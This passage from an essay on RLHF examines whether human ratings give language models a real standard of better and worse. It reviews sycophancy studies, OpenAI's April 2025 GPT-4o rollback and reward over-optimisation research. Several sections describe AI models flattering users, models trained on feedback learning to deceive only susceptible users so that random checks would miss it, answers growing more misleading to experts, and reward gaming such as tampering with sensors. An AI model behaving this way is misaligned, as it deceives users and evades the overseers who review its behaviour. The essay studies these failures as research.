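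Instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and a rater could reasonably wonder whose idea of harm to apply. Coyne thinks this may partly explain why raters so often disagree. He recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities. Designers could decide on tone, knowledgeable raters could check a medication dose, and a representative panel could decide whether a chatbot should take a position on a political controversy. In the candle case, raters would judge the accuracy of the warning and the warmth of the reply separately, whereas a single choice between two answers combines them.

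### How far raters agree

InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. Very different patterns of disagreement could produce that figure. If all the comparisons were equally contentious, raters would split about 84 to 16 on each. Alternatively, raters might be unanimous on 46% of comparisons and choose at random on the rest, in which case more than half of the individual ratings would carry no information. OpenAI had also chosen the raters partly for agreeing with its researchers, so a less selected group might have agreed less.

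Agreement among raters doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since they can share a misconception or a taste. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied which features of an answer predict people's choices. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers differed on 23 features in each of 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that Anthropic collected from paid crowdworkers. A simple statistical model using these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not seen, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

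A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid and scored each answer's agreeableness from 0, for a strong challenge, to 6, for explicit validation. The grader matched the majority of human judges on 92% of a 299-item test set. The researchers then counted how often people preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

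They compared three groups of people. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers had instructions to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website that compares models, voted on answers to their own prompts. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, came from five countries. The differences, in percentage points, were:

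| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Community Alignment's annotators, who were paid and given instructions, favoured agreement slightly more overall than Arena's users did. But when a user's moral claim was invalid, Arena's users strongly preferred the answer that validated it, while the annotators slightly preferred the one that did not. The instructions may explain some of this difference, but the groups also saw different prompts and answers from different models, so the cause is unclear from this comparison.

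Even Arena's users are an imperfect guide to thumbs-up clicks. They come to compare models, and they judge two answers against each other. The few people who click in an ordinary chat are often reacting to an answer about their own lives.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI used such clicks in training an update to GPT-4o, which it rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives the example of a user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". The model called this "incredibly powerful".

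By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on "short-term feedback". The second, a fuller account published on May 2, described an update that combined several changes, including the new reward signal from clicks, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

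OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour more agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the episode does not isolate the effect of thumbs-up clicks on a model.

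An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose that the primary reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 1, and that the thumbs reward favours the flattering answer by 2. If the thumbs reward has weight w, the candid answer leads by

1 − 2w.

The lead disappears at w = 0.5, and above that the flattering answer has the higher total. Using the formula for the optimum from the previous section, with β = 0.5 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, the results are:

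| Weight of the thumbs reward | Candid answer's lead | Probability of the candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.12 |

The order of the answers flips at one point, but the model's behaviour changes gradually, and flattery is already more common at a thumbs weight of 0.25. If the developers set the thumbs weight to 0.4, the candid answer still leads by 0.2. If they instead leave out the thumbs reward and cut the primary reward's weight from 1 to 0.7, it leads by 0.7. With the thumbs weight at 0.4 and the primary weight at 0.7, it trails by 0.1, so a team that tested each change separately would miss the reversal.

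OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. But the A/B tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such measures. The tests could therefore miss much the same problems as the new reward.

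None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, while others worried more about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable numbers and released the update because users seemed to like it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

That verdict treats users' clicks as fallible evidence of quality. OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy, so by those rules the testers were right and the clicks were misleading. Under Coyne's authority model, OpenAI would have needed another reason to overrule its users, such as that the few who clicked did not represent the rest. In its first account, OpenAI used a different standard, promising to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which sets their later opinions against their immediate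 ones.

OpenAI still considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to hold back a model over problems with its behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

### Experiments with an independent check

In the GPT-4o episode, several things changed at once, and OpenAI's own judgement was the final test. Researchers can see more clearly whether a higher-rated answer is worse by choosing questions whose answers they already know.

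In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model would score true answers above sycophantic ones, using 266 common misconceptions. For each misconception they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that supported the misconception persuasively. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, using an earlier reward model.

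They also asked five crowdworkers to compare each sycophantic answer with a correction that included an explanation. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. They could not look anything up, and they did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their errors came from being persuaded rather than from wanting their own beliefs confirmed.

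In another experiment, a model instructed to be sycophantic produced 4,096 answers about each misconception, and the Claude 2 reward model selected the one it scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic. An ideal selector that always preferred truthful answers still selected sycophantic ones about 25% of the time, presumably because some batches contained no truthful answer. When the researchers added a request for truthful answers before each conversation, the reward model selected truthful answers more often. So the network could already distinguish truth from flattery better than its ordinary scores suggested.

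Ratings are not the only cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed. During reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that users said they liked and to repeat users' mistakes. Yet when the researchers used the same reward model to select among another model's answers, some kinds of sycophancy declined.

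*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how well people judge a model's answers, using a set of questions and a set of programming problems whose results could be checked automatically. The researchers recruited experts to judge answers from a model before and after RLHF. They compared how often the experts approved of answers with how often the answers were correct, and measured the false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the experts accepted as right. If a model gives 40 wrong answers and the experts accept 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

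The researchers calculated this rate only on tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a rise means that the wrong answers became more convincing. They report that the rate rose on both sets of tasks, and that approval rose out of proportion to correctness.

### What happens under stronger optimisation

A reward model with occasional errors may still be a good guide to ordinary answers. But training searches for whatever scores highest, including answers that score highly by mistake. Researchers call the resulting decline in answer quality over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward is an imperfect measure of quality.

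Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for many human ratings. They replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict those choices. Finally, they optimised a language model for a proxy's score and scored its answers with the gold model.

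The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. For best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy selects the best of n answers, the gain in the gold score closely followed

gain = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at d = a/b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak comes when the proxy selects from about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

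Random errors alone would not necessarily produce this decline. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus unrelated noise, with the gold score and the noise normally distributed and equally variable, answers that scored 2 above the mean on the proxy would on average score 1 above the mean on the gold model, and those that scored 10 above would score 5 above. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores would therefore still raise the expected gold score, by half as much as the proxy score rose. Because the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that the noise must have taken a different form or that something else was also going wrong. For example, the search may find unusual answers that the proxy systematically overrates.

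A KL penalty did not remove the problem in their experiments. It worked like stopping the training early, and gave no better gold score for a given amount of drift. Larger proxies and more comparisons did help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

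√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. Extra drift stops paying off once K exceeds roughly log M. Extra data pay off slowly. If K is large enough not to matter, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the gain by only about 41%.

Gao's gold model is itself a reward model that OpenAI trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT. When the gold score falls, the proxy has failed to predict one set of ratings. These experiments do not show whether those ratings were right, a limitation that bears directly on Sutton's claim. They are more useful as a model of real training, since Aouad and colleagues assume that the true reward is "never observed" and reaches the training procedure only through comparisons.

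When users supply the reward, a model can also raise it by influencing them. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to win approval. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify those users and manipulate only them, so a developer who sampled conversations at random would mostly have seen good behaviour. Real people may react differently from simulated ones, but nothing in the reward penalized this strategy.

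### Sycophancy since 2025

All of these experiments except Aouad's used models or reward models from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since been able to learn from the research and the GPT-4o episode, and newer measurements vary widely between models.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a chatbot into agreeing when it should not, and sent them to 14 models. Depending on the model, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The messages were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't represent ordinary conversations, but the lowest suggests that a commercial model can almost entirely resist this kind of pressure. Models agreed inappropriately about 34% of the time when users sounded closed to disagreement, and 14% when they sounded open to it. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the average rate by 7 percentage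 points.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) still finds sycophancy, measured by agreement and flattery, on average in all 30 tasks it covers. That result combines data from GPT-5.2 and the much older GPT-4o, so it does not show how much the newer model contributed.

Replacing human raters with AI graders does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that promoted either one of 20 such values or its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the rubrics promoted the values and 36.9% when they promoted the opposites. The difference is small, and the researchers had chosen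 these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, promoting a value sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

People reward some forms of sycophancy more than others. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher on average, in both imagined situations and live conversations. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, a form of sycophancy that may be more harmful.

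Too much flattery can also make people trust an answer less. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed people answers with five levels of validation and found that trust and perceived competence rose and then fell as validation increased. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people trusted an AI more when it seemed excited, but that other aspects of sycophancy were associated with lower trust. A reward based on ratings would therefore push a model towards the amount of flattery that people find convincing, rather than towards unlimited flattery.

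Ratings may penalise candour. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an "objective" one and several sycophantic ones. On a benchmark of opinions, the ordinary assistant agreed with users 71.7% of the time, the objective one 54.8%, and the most sycophantic one 89.5%. The objective assistant was more accurate under pressure, but people found it less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. They rated the ordinary and sycophantic assistants about equally. Used as reward, these ratings would have penalised the objective assistant without favouring the most sycophantic one over the ordinary one.

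### What a mistaken rating is mistaken about

The evidence that ratings err also suggests that they supply a standard of better or worse. To show that ratings were wrong, each researcher needed a second standard, such as an answer key, a list of misconceptions or a gold model. The ratings conflicted with it because they ranked answers by a different standard. A chess program rewarded for losing has a standard too, and will learn to lose. Optimisation could not have pushed models towards persuasive falsehoods if the scores had not ranked some answers above others.

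A more careful defence of Sutton would accept that ratings rank answers but deny that there is any truth behind the ranking. Sutton told Patel that a prior must be a prior belief about something. By the same reasoning, a rating should be a judgement about something, and training should have some access to that thing. Whether these conditions hold depends on what the raters were judging.

The automatic checks that exposed people's errors on programming problems could have provided the reward instead of ratings. Where no such check exists, training can reward accuracy only as far as raters know the facts. Ratings still favor the truth to some extent, since Sharma's crowdworkers tended to prefer it and the ratings in HH-RLHF rewarded it. Collecting more ratings reduces random error, but it does not correct a misconception that most raters share and may only make the reward model more confident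 of it.

When raters extend the designers' judgement, their ratings can be checked against what the designers themselves would say. Training can use that standard only to the extent that the designers put it into instructions, rubrics and reward signals. In April 2025, OpenAI's primary reward captured part of the company's standard, but no reward signal captured another part, its testers' feeling that something was off.

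Ratings supply a standard most directly when raters have the authority to decide which answer is better. Calling their ratings inaccurate makes least sense in this case, because there is no further standard to check them against. Such authority is rare, because few developers choose raters to represent the public or promise to accept what they decide.

Sutton's defenders have their strongest case when nobody has decided which role the raters play. If one rater applies company policy, another her own taste and a third her guess at public opinion, the reward model still fits a single scale to all their choices. Training then follows a definite ranking, but it may be one that no rater, designer or user would endorse. The developers could not say what would determine whether the top-ranked answer is the right one to give.

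The candle shop example raises a different difficulty, which clear instructions would not remove. Suppose everyone agrees that the better answer is the one that serves the woman's interests. She reads the encouraging answer, feels understood and clicks thumbs-up. The click accurately records that she liked the answer. But whether it served her interests depends largely on how the shop does over the following year, which neither she nor any rater could observe when judging the answer.

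## How ratings differ from rewards in the physical world

The owner of the candle shop could rate the chatbot's answer again a year later, based on whether the shop had made money, which neither she nor a rater could have known when the answer was first rated. Sutton described this difference before he spoke to Patel, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a book chapter he wrote with David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind.

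### Before and after the consequences

Silver and Sutton use *prejudgement* for a person's judgement of a system's action or proposal made without observing the consequences. They say that language models typically learn from rewards based on prejudgements. A *grounded reward* measures the action's effect on the environment. For instance, a health assistant's reward could depend on changes in a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results.

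Their example of a cake illustrates the distinction. An expert who reads a recipe and predicts a good cake is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty is supplying a grounded reward. Both are giving an opinion, and the expert's may be better informed, but only the eater's is a response to an actual cake.

Human judgement can be grounded or ungrounded. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, even though people are part of that experience. They also count a person's report of fatigue after exercise, or of pain from a headache, as grounded. They list "likes" as a possible reward signal, alongside profit, exam results and energy consumption. Sutton therefore cannot dismiss a thumbs-up merely because it comes from a person.

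Four signals show how the distinction applies to chatbots. The first three concern the wine stain from earlier.

| Signal | What has happened by then | What the signal leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A rater prefers blotting to scrubbing | The rater has read two answers | Whether either method works |
| A user clicks thumbs-up on reading the advice | The user has read one answer and liked it | Whether the stain will come out |
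| A user clicks thumbs-up after blotting | The stain has come out | Whether another method would have worked better |
| A program passes its unit tests | The code has run on the tested inputs | Whether it works on other inputs, or does what its owner needs |

The rater's comparison is a prejudgement, and the last two signals are grounded. The click on reading is harder to place, because whether a reward is grounded depends on which outcome it is supposed to measure. The click measures a consequence of the answer if the aim is to please the reader, but if the aim is to save the carpet, she is prejudging the advice much as a rater would. Silver and Sutton include likes in their list without discussing this. Most clicks are probably prejudgements, since the button sits next to an answer the user has just read.

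This also applies to verifiable rewards. Silver and Sutton welcome systems that run their own code and observe the result, as happens in a unit test. But the programmer who wrote the test had to guess which inputs would matter, so a sorting program can pass twenty tests and still fail on an empty list. A proof checker is more reliable because a formal proof that it accepts is valid, though someone still has to translate the original question correctly into formal language.

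An answer key can be a worse source of reward than either human ratings or the physical world. Silver and Sutton warn that a system trained to match experts' answers may inherit the experts' mistakes. They suggest that such a system might have reasoned about physics in Newtonian terms three hundred years ago. An automatic check against an answer key from that period would have marked a correct relativistic answer wrong every time. Although the check would be verifiable and involve no human rater, its reward would still depend on what experts believed.

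Comparisons between video clips can be grounded in consequences. The people who trained Christiano's simulated robot in 2017 saw it move, so they could tell whether it had completed its backflip. The method that became RLHF thus started with judges who could see at least some of the consequences. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), an expert compared 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft. The expert saw how each attempt went but no scores, and could prefer the faster landing when both craft landed on the pad.

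This advantage is easy to lose. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a model that interprets images scored clips of behaviour even when the camera angle hid the outcome that mattered for the task. The researchers discovered the problem only when people looked at the clips, and then rendered the clips again. Raters of text have the same problem with nearly every outcome, because someone who reads advice about a carpet can't see the carpet.

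### The ceiling on what raters can teach

Silver and Sutton claim that relying on prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance". They reason that a system cannot discover a strategy its raters undervalue, because each time it tries the strategy, the low reward makes it less likely to try it again.

The formula for the optimum, given in the section on training, shows the effect. Suppose a model suggests two cake recipes equally often, one with butter and one with olive oil. Expert bakers who have never tried the olive-oil version score the butter recipe 1 point higher. With β = 0.5, training reduces the olive-oil recipe's share to about 12%. If people who had eaten both cakes scored the olive-oil one 1 point higher, training would instead raise its share to 88%. More ratings from the same bakers would not help. Lowering β to 0.25, which gives their scores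 more influence, would reduce the olive-oil recipe's share to about 2%.

Silver and Sutton's evidence comes from systems that learned from outcomes. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, discovered strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play, some of which expert raters might well have marked down. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, started with around 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and produced another hundred million by working with a proof checker. These examples show that grounded rewards can take a system past human knowledge, but not where the limit lies for a system trained on ratings. Both also come from fields where results are easy to check.

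The limit that human ratings place on a model may be fairly high, since people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. An expert's prejudgement also draws on a good deal of past experience. A baker who has made a thousand cakes has learned from how they turned out, and a professional cleaner's opinion on removing red wine may be more useful than one user's report about one carpet. Prejudgement is least reliable for ideas unlike anything the rater has seen work or fail. Silver and Sutton care most about such ideas because they want machines to make discoveries, but most questions that people ask a chatbot do not require a discovery.

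A remark later in their chapter locates the problem more precisely. Silver and Sutton write that RLHF avoided the need for value functions by using human experts in place of values that a machine estimates. In the chess program, the value function gave the position after the bishop's capture a value of 0.4. If the program then made a losing move, the prediction error would be

−1 + 0 − 0.4 = −1.4,

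and the procedure would lower the estimate. A rater who approves of the carpet advice is also estimating how things will turn out. But RLHF uses that estimate as the reward itself, so no later event corrects it. If the rater was wrong about hot water, training makes the model wrong about hot water too.

Sutton could object that ratings estimate what is right and that RLHF has no built-in step for checking the estimate. This is a better objection than the one he gave Patel, that there is no right thing for a language model to say.

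### Where an animal's reward comes from

Reward signals always arise within the animal, as Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) explain in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, though Sutton's examples of nuts and pain might suggest that rewards come from the physical world. A nut contains fat and protein, but nothing in it is a reward until an animal's brain responds to it. Singh, Lewis and Barto call the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, in which reward arrives from the surroundings, "seriously misleading" as a picture of animals.

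Their alternative divides the environment into an external part, which contains the tree and the nut, and an internal part, which contains the animal's own body and the brain systems that produce reward. The "agent" is only the part that learns and decides. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues add the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's distinction between rewards, which are objects or events that make an animal come back for more, and reward signals, which neurons produce. In these terms, the nut is a reward and the number in a learning algorithm is a reward signal.

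In Singh's account, a squirrel's reward comes from outside the part of the squirrel that decides, much as a reward model's output comes from outside the language model. This weakens the objection that ratings differ from animal rewards because a rating comes from outside the model, while a squirrel's reward is its own.

A more important difference is that an animal's reward depends on the animal's condition. *Reward Bases*, a model of how brains might handle several needs at once, expresses this as

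reward = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …,

where each r measures what something offers towards one need and each m measures how strong that need is at the moment. Suppose a nut offers 1 unit of food and no water, and a berry offers 0.3 of food and 0.8 of water. For a squirrel with a hunger of 1 and a thirst of 0.1, the nut is worth 1 and the berry 0.38. For one with a hunger of 0.1 and a thirst of 1, the nut is worth 0.1 and the berry 0.83. Neither the nut nor the berry has changed.

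Until developers retrain a reward model, it gives a particular answer to a particular prompt the same score, whatever state the language model is in. Any needs that affect the score are the rater's or the user's. A rating can therefore rank answers as better or worse for a person, but it does not track any condition of the language model that the answer improves or damages. Sutton's stated argument does not require such a condition, since a chess program has no need that winning satisfies.

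### Dopamine and surprise

Neuroscientists link reward in the brain to dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release. On the standard account, these neurons signal a reward-prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, rather than reward itself. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* summarises how their activity rises above its usual level when a reward is better than expected, does not change when the animal fully predicted the reward, and falls when an expected reward does not arrive.

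If an animal expects a reward of 0.6 and gets 1, the prediction error is 0.4. If it gets 0.6, the error is zero, and if it gets nothing, the error is −0.6. The theory behind this is temporal-difference learning, which Sutton helped develop. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) describe how closely the activity of dopamine neurons matched the errors in Sutton's equations. They call the hypothesis that these neurons signal prediction errors one of the most influential in neuroscience, "although not without controversy".

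RLHF does a similar subtraction when it takes the baseline away from the score. This similarity in arithmetic is no reason to think that a language model finds a high score pleasant, just as the chess program's equations are no reason to think that it enjoys capturing a bishop.

Recent experiments also suggest that dopamine signals more than errors in predicting reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine release while rats learned that one neutral cue predicted another, before any reward was involved. Dopamine release tracked errors in these predictions as well as errors in predicting reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* that some dopamine signals concern which action the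 animal takes, independently of value.

These results make it harder to say that animals learn from reward while language models merely learn to predict, since animals also seem to do a lot of predicting. Sutton's view allows for this, because he says in his lecture slides describing an agent's experience that predictive learning involves experience. The rats predicted events in a world they were moving through, whereas a base model learns to predict text that someone else has already written.

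### How evolution and designers choose a reward

A brain that computes reward still needs a rule for computing it, and in animals evolution shaped that rule. Singh and colleagues simulated this process to learn what a good rule would look like. They measured an agent's *fitness*, or how well it did over its life, separately from its *reward*, the number it learned from. They tried thousands of reward functions and kept whichever one produced the fittest agents.

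In one experiment the agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The researchers compared 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

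| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 0.5 |

For a hungry agent, being thirsty carried an extra penalty of 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty like this, and performance fell quickly as the penalty moved away from 0.04. Agents that were rewarded too much for avoiding thirst drank often and did not eat enough.

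A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food appeared inside boxes only in the second half of the agent's life, so the agent could not gain any fitness during the first 10,000 steps. The best reward function still gave a hungry agent slightly more reward when a box was half open. Agents with this reward practised opening empty boxes, so they could start eating as soon as the food appeared.

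A reward grounded in the physical world need not correspond to an immediate bodily need. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* describes monkeys that press a bar for a chance to look out of a window, and hungry rats that explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating.

A designer writes the rule that rewards a robot, and the rule can go wrong in ways the designer did not foresee. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, a program that earned points for hitting targets learned to drive its boat in circles to hit them, even while the boat was on fire, without finishing the race. Designers usually respond by changing the reward and trying again. They can also let a language model propose reward functions and test many of them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports that such searches can produce better rewards than people write by hand.

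In all these cases, the reward can be tested against a separate result. Singh and colleagues counted how long an agent went without hunger. To test a thumbs-up in the same way, a developer would first have to decide what to count. Meta researchers came close to doing this when they rewarded a chatbot for hearts, a signal they chose partly because it was linked to users returning later. The simulated evolution had selected a penalty for thirst in a similar way. But the later outcome in Meta's case was use of the product, and people also return to things that are bad for them.

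### Robots and programs that people train directly

People can also supply reward to a robot or program while it acts. In TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, a trainer watches the program and presses one button for approval and another for disapproval. The program learns to predict the trainer's response to each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up the responses it expects in the future, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer has already considered where the action will lead. A button press thus serves as a value estimate, much like a rating in RLHF, though the trainer sees the results as they happen and can change her mind.

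Research on training programs with human reward found that people do not give reward in the way the standard theory assumes. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal asked people to teach a simulated kitchen robot and found that many used reward to encourage what they wanted the robot to do next, as well as to judge what it had just done. They also gave more praise than criticism. Knox and Stone later showed that if a trainer's responses are positive on average, a program that adds up future reward can collect more reward by going round in circles than by finishing the task. A chatbot cannot do this when each training episode consists of a single answer.

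James MacGlashan and colleagues found in 2017 that people's feedback depends partly on how well the learner is already doing. A trainer may praise a clumsy attempt from a beginner and ignore the same attempt from one that has done better. Such feedback resembles a prediction error more than a fixed reward. They designed a learning method, COACH, that treats feedback this way, and used it to train a physical robot.

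People who train robots by giving feedback differ from RLHF raters mainly in what they can see. Both bring expectations, habits and blind spots to their judgments. But a trainer who watches a robot knock over a cup can press the disapproval button a second later, while a rater has usually moved on to other answers long before anyone follows the advice in the ones just rated, and so doesn't see how it turns out.

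### Delay, cost and gaming

The differences between ratings and rewards in the physical world do not all point the same way.

| | Rating in RLHF | Animal's reward | Robot's or program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A rater or user, often through a reward model | Brain systems that evolution shaped | A formula or test that a designer chose |
| Delay | Comes after the answer, usually before its results | Often comes well after the actions that led to it | Comes at each step or at the end of a task |
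| Dependence on consequences | Weak, unless the judge waits to see them | Strong, through the body and senses | As strong as the sensors or tests allow |
| Cost of mistakes to the learner | None beyond a lower score | Hunger, injury or death | Damage to a real robot, or almost nothing in simulation |
| Gaming | Persuading or flattering the judge | Drugs or electrical stimulation of the brain | Tampering with a sensor, or exploiting a badly written rule |

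Delay makes physical rewards difficult to learn from. According to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, rewards in nature are sparse and always come after the action, while the animal keeps moving and taking in new sensations. The animal has to work out which of many earlier actions led to the reward. A rating avoids much of this difficulty because it is attached to one answer. However, the rating comes quickly only because the judge does not wait to see the answer's consequences.

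The consequences of mistakes limit physical learning even more. In *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*, Harris (2025) reports a discussion about letting a program that learns by trial and error control the magnets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said that a mistake would send protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Physicist Kyle Cranmer added that even harmless experiments take time and money, unlike games of Go. Silver agreed that such learning suits areas where mistakes are small.

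A language model can give terrible carpet advice thousands of times during training without anyone ruining a carpet. If the model still gives that advice after training, the user suffers the harm. Harm explains why a bad physical action tends to leave evidence, but it doesn't explain what makes something a goal. Sutton accepts that a chess program has a goal, even though it loses only points when it is checkmated. He therefore cannot rely on the intuition, which some people may share, that nothing can be better or worse for a learner that risks nothing.

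Learners can game every kind of reward. Singh and colleagues note that animals will work enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of the brain even when they lack nothing. If a sensor replaces the rater, a model can no longer earn reward through flattery, but it has an incentive to feed the sensor false input or disable it.

### Evolved reward as a proxy

Defenders of ratings can argue that Sutton's favourite examples, animals such as squirrels, have the same defect as RLHF because they also learn from proxies. Natural selection depends on survival and reproduction, but animals learn from taste, pain, warmth and play. These stand in for reproductive success as a rating stands in for a good answer. Animals will even eat food that does their bodies no apparent good. If a system that learns from a proxy has no real standard of better or worse, then animals don't have one either.

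The simulations strengthen this objection. In the grid world, agents whose reward simply copied fitness ended up less fit than agents whose reward also penalised thirst. The second reward was a proxy for fitness, but it gave the learner earlier and more useful guidance than fitness itself did, so learning from a proxy is not inherently inferior.

The strongest argument for a difference is that evolved rewards are tested by survival, while ratings don't have to pass a comparable test. An animal that found starvation rewarding, for example, would leave few descendants. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) models this test. Each simulated agent inherits a reward function from its parent and uses it to learn during its life. Age and energy determine when an agent dies or has offspring, so no central judge has to compare the agents. Reward functions that lead to more offspring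 become more common.

Natural selection tests animals' rewards without depending on anyone's opinion, and ratings seemed to Sutton to lack such a test. But natural selection is slow and tests rewards only in conditions that the animals' ancestors met, so it did not prepare animals for brain electrodes or refined drugs. It also favours whatever helps genes to spread, which may not be good for the animal, let alone for anyone else.

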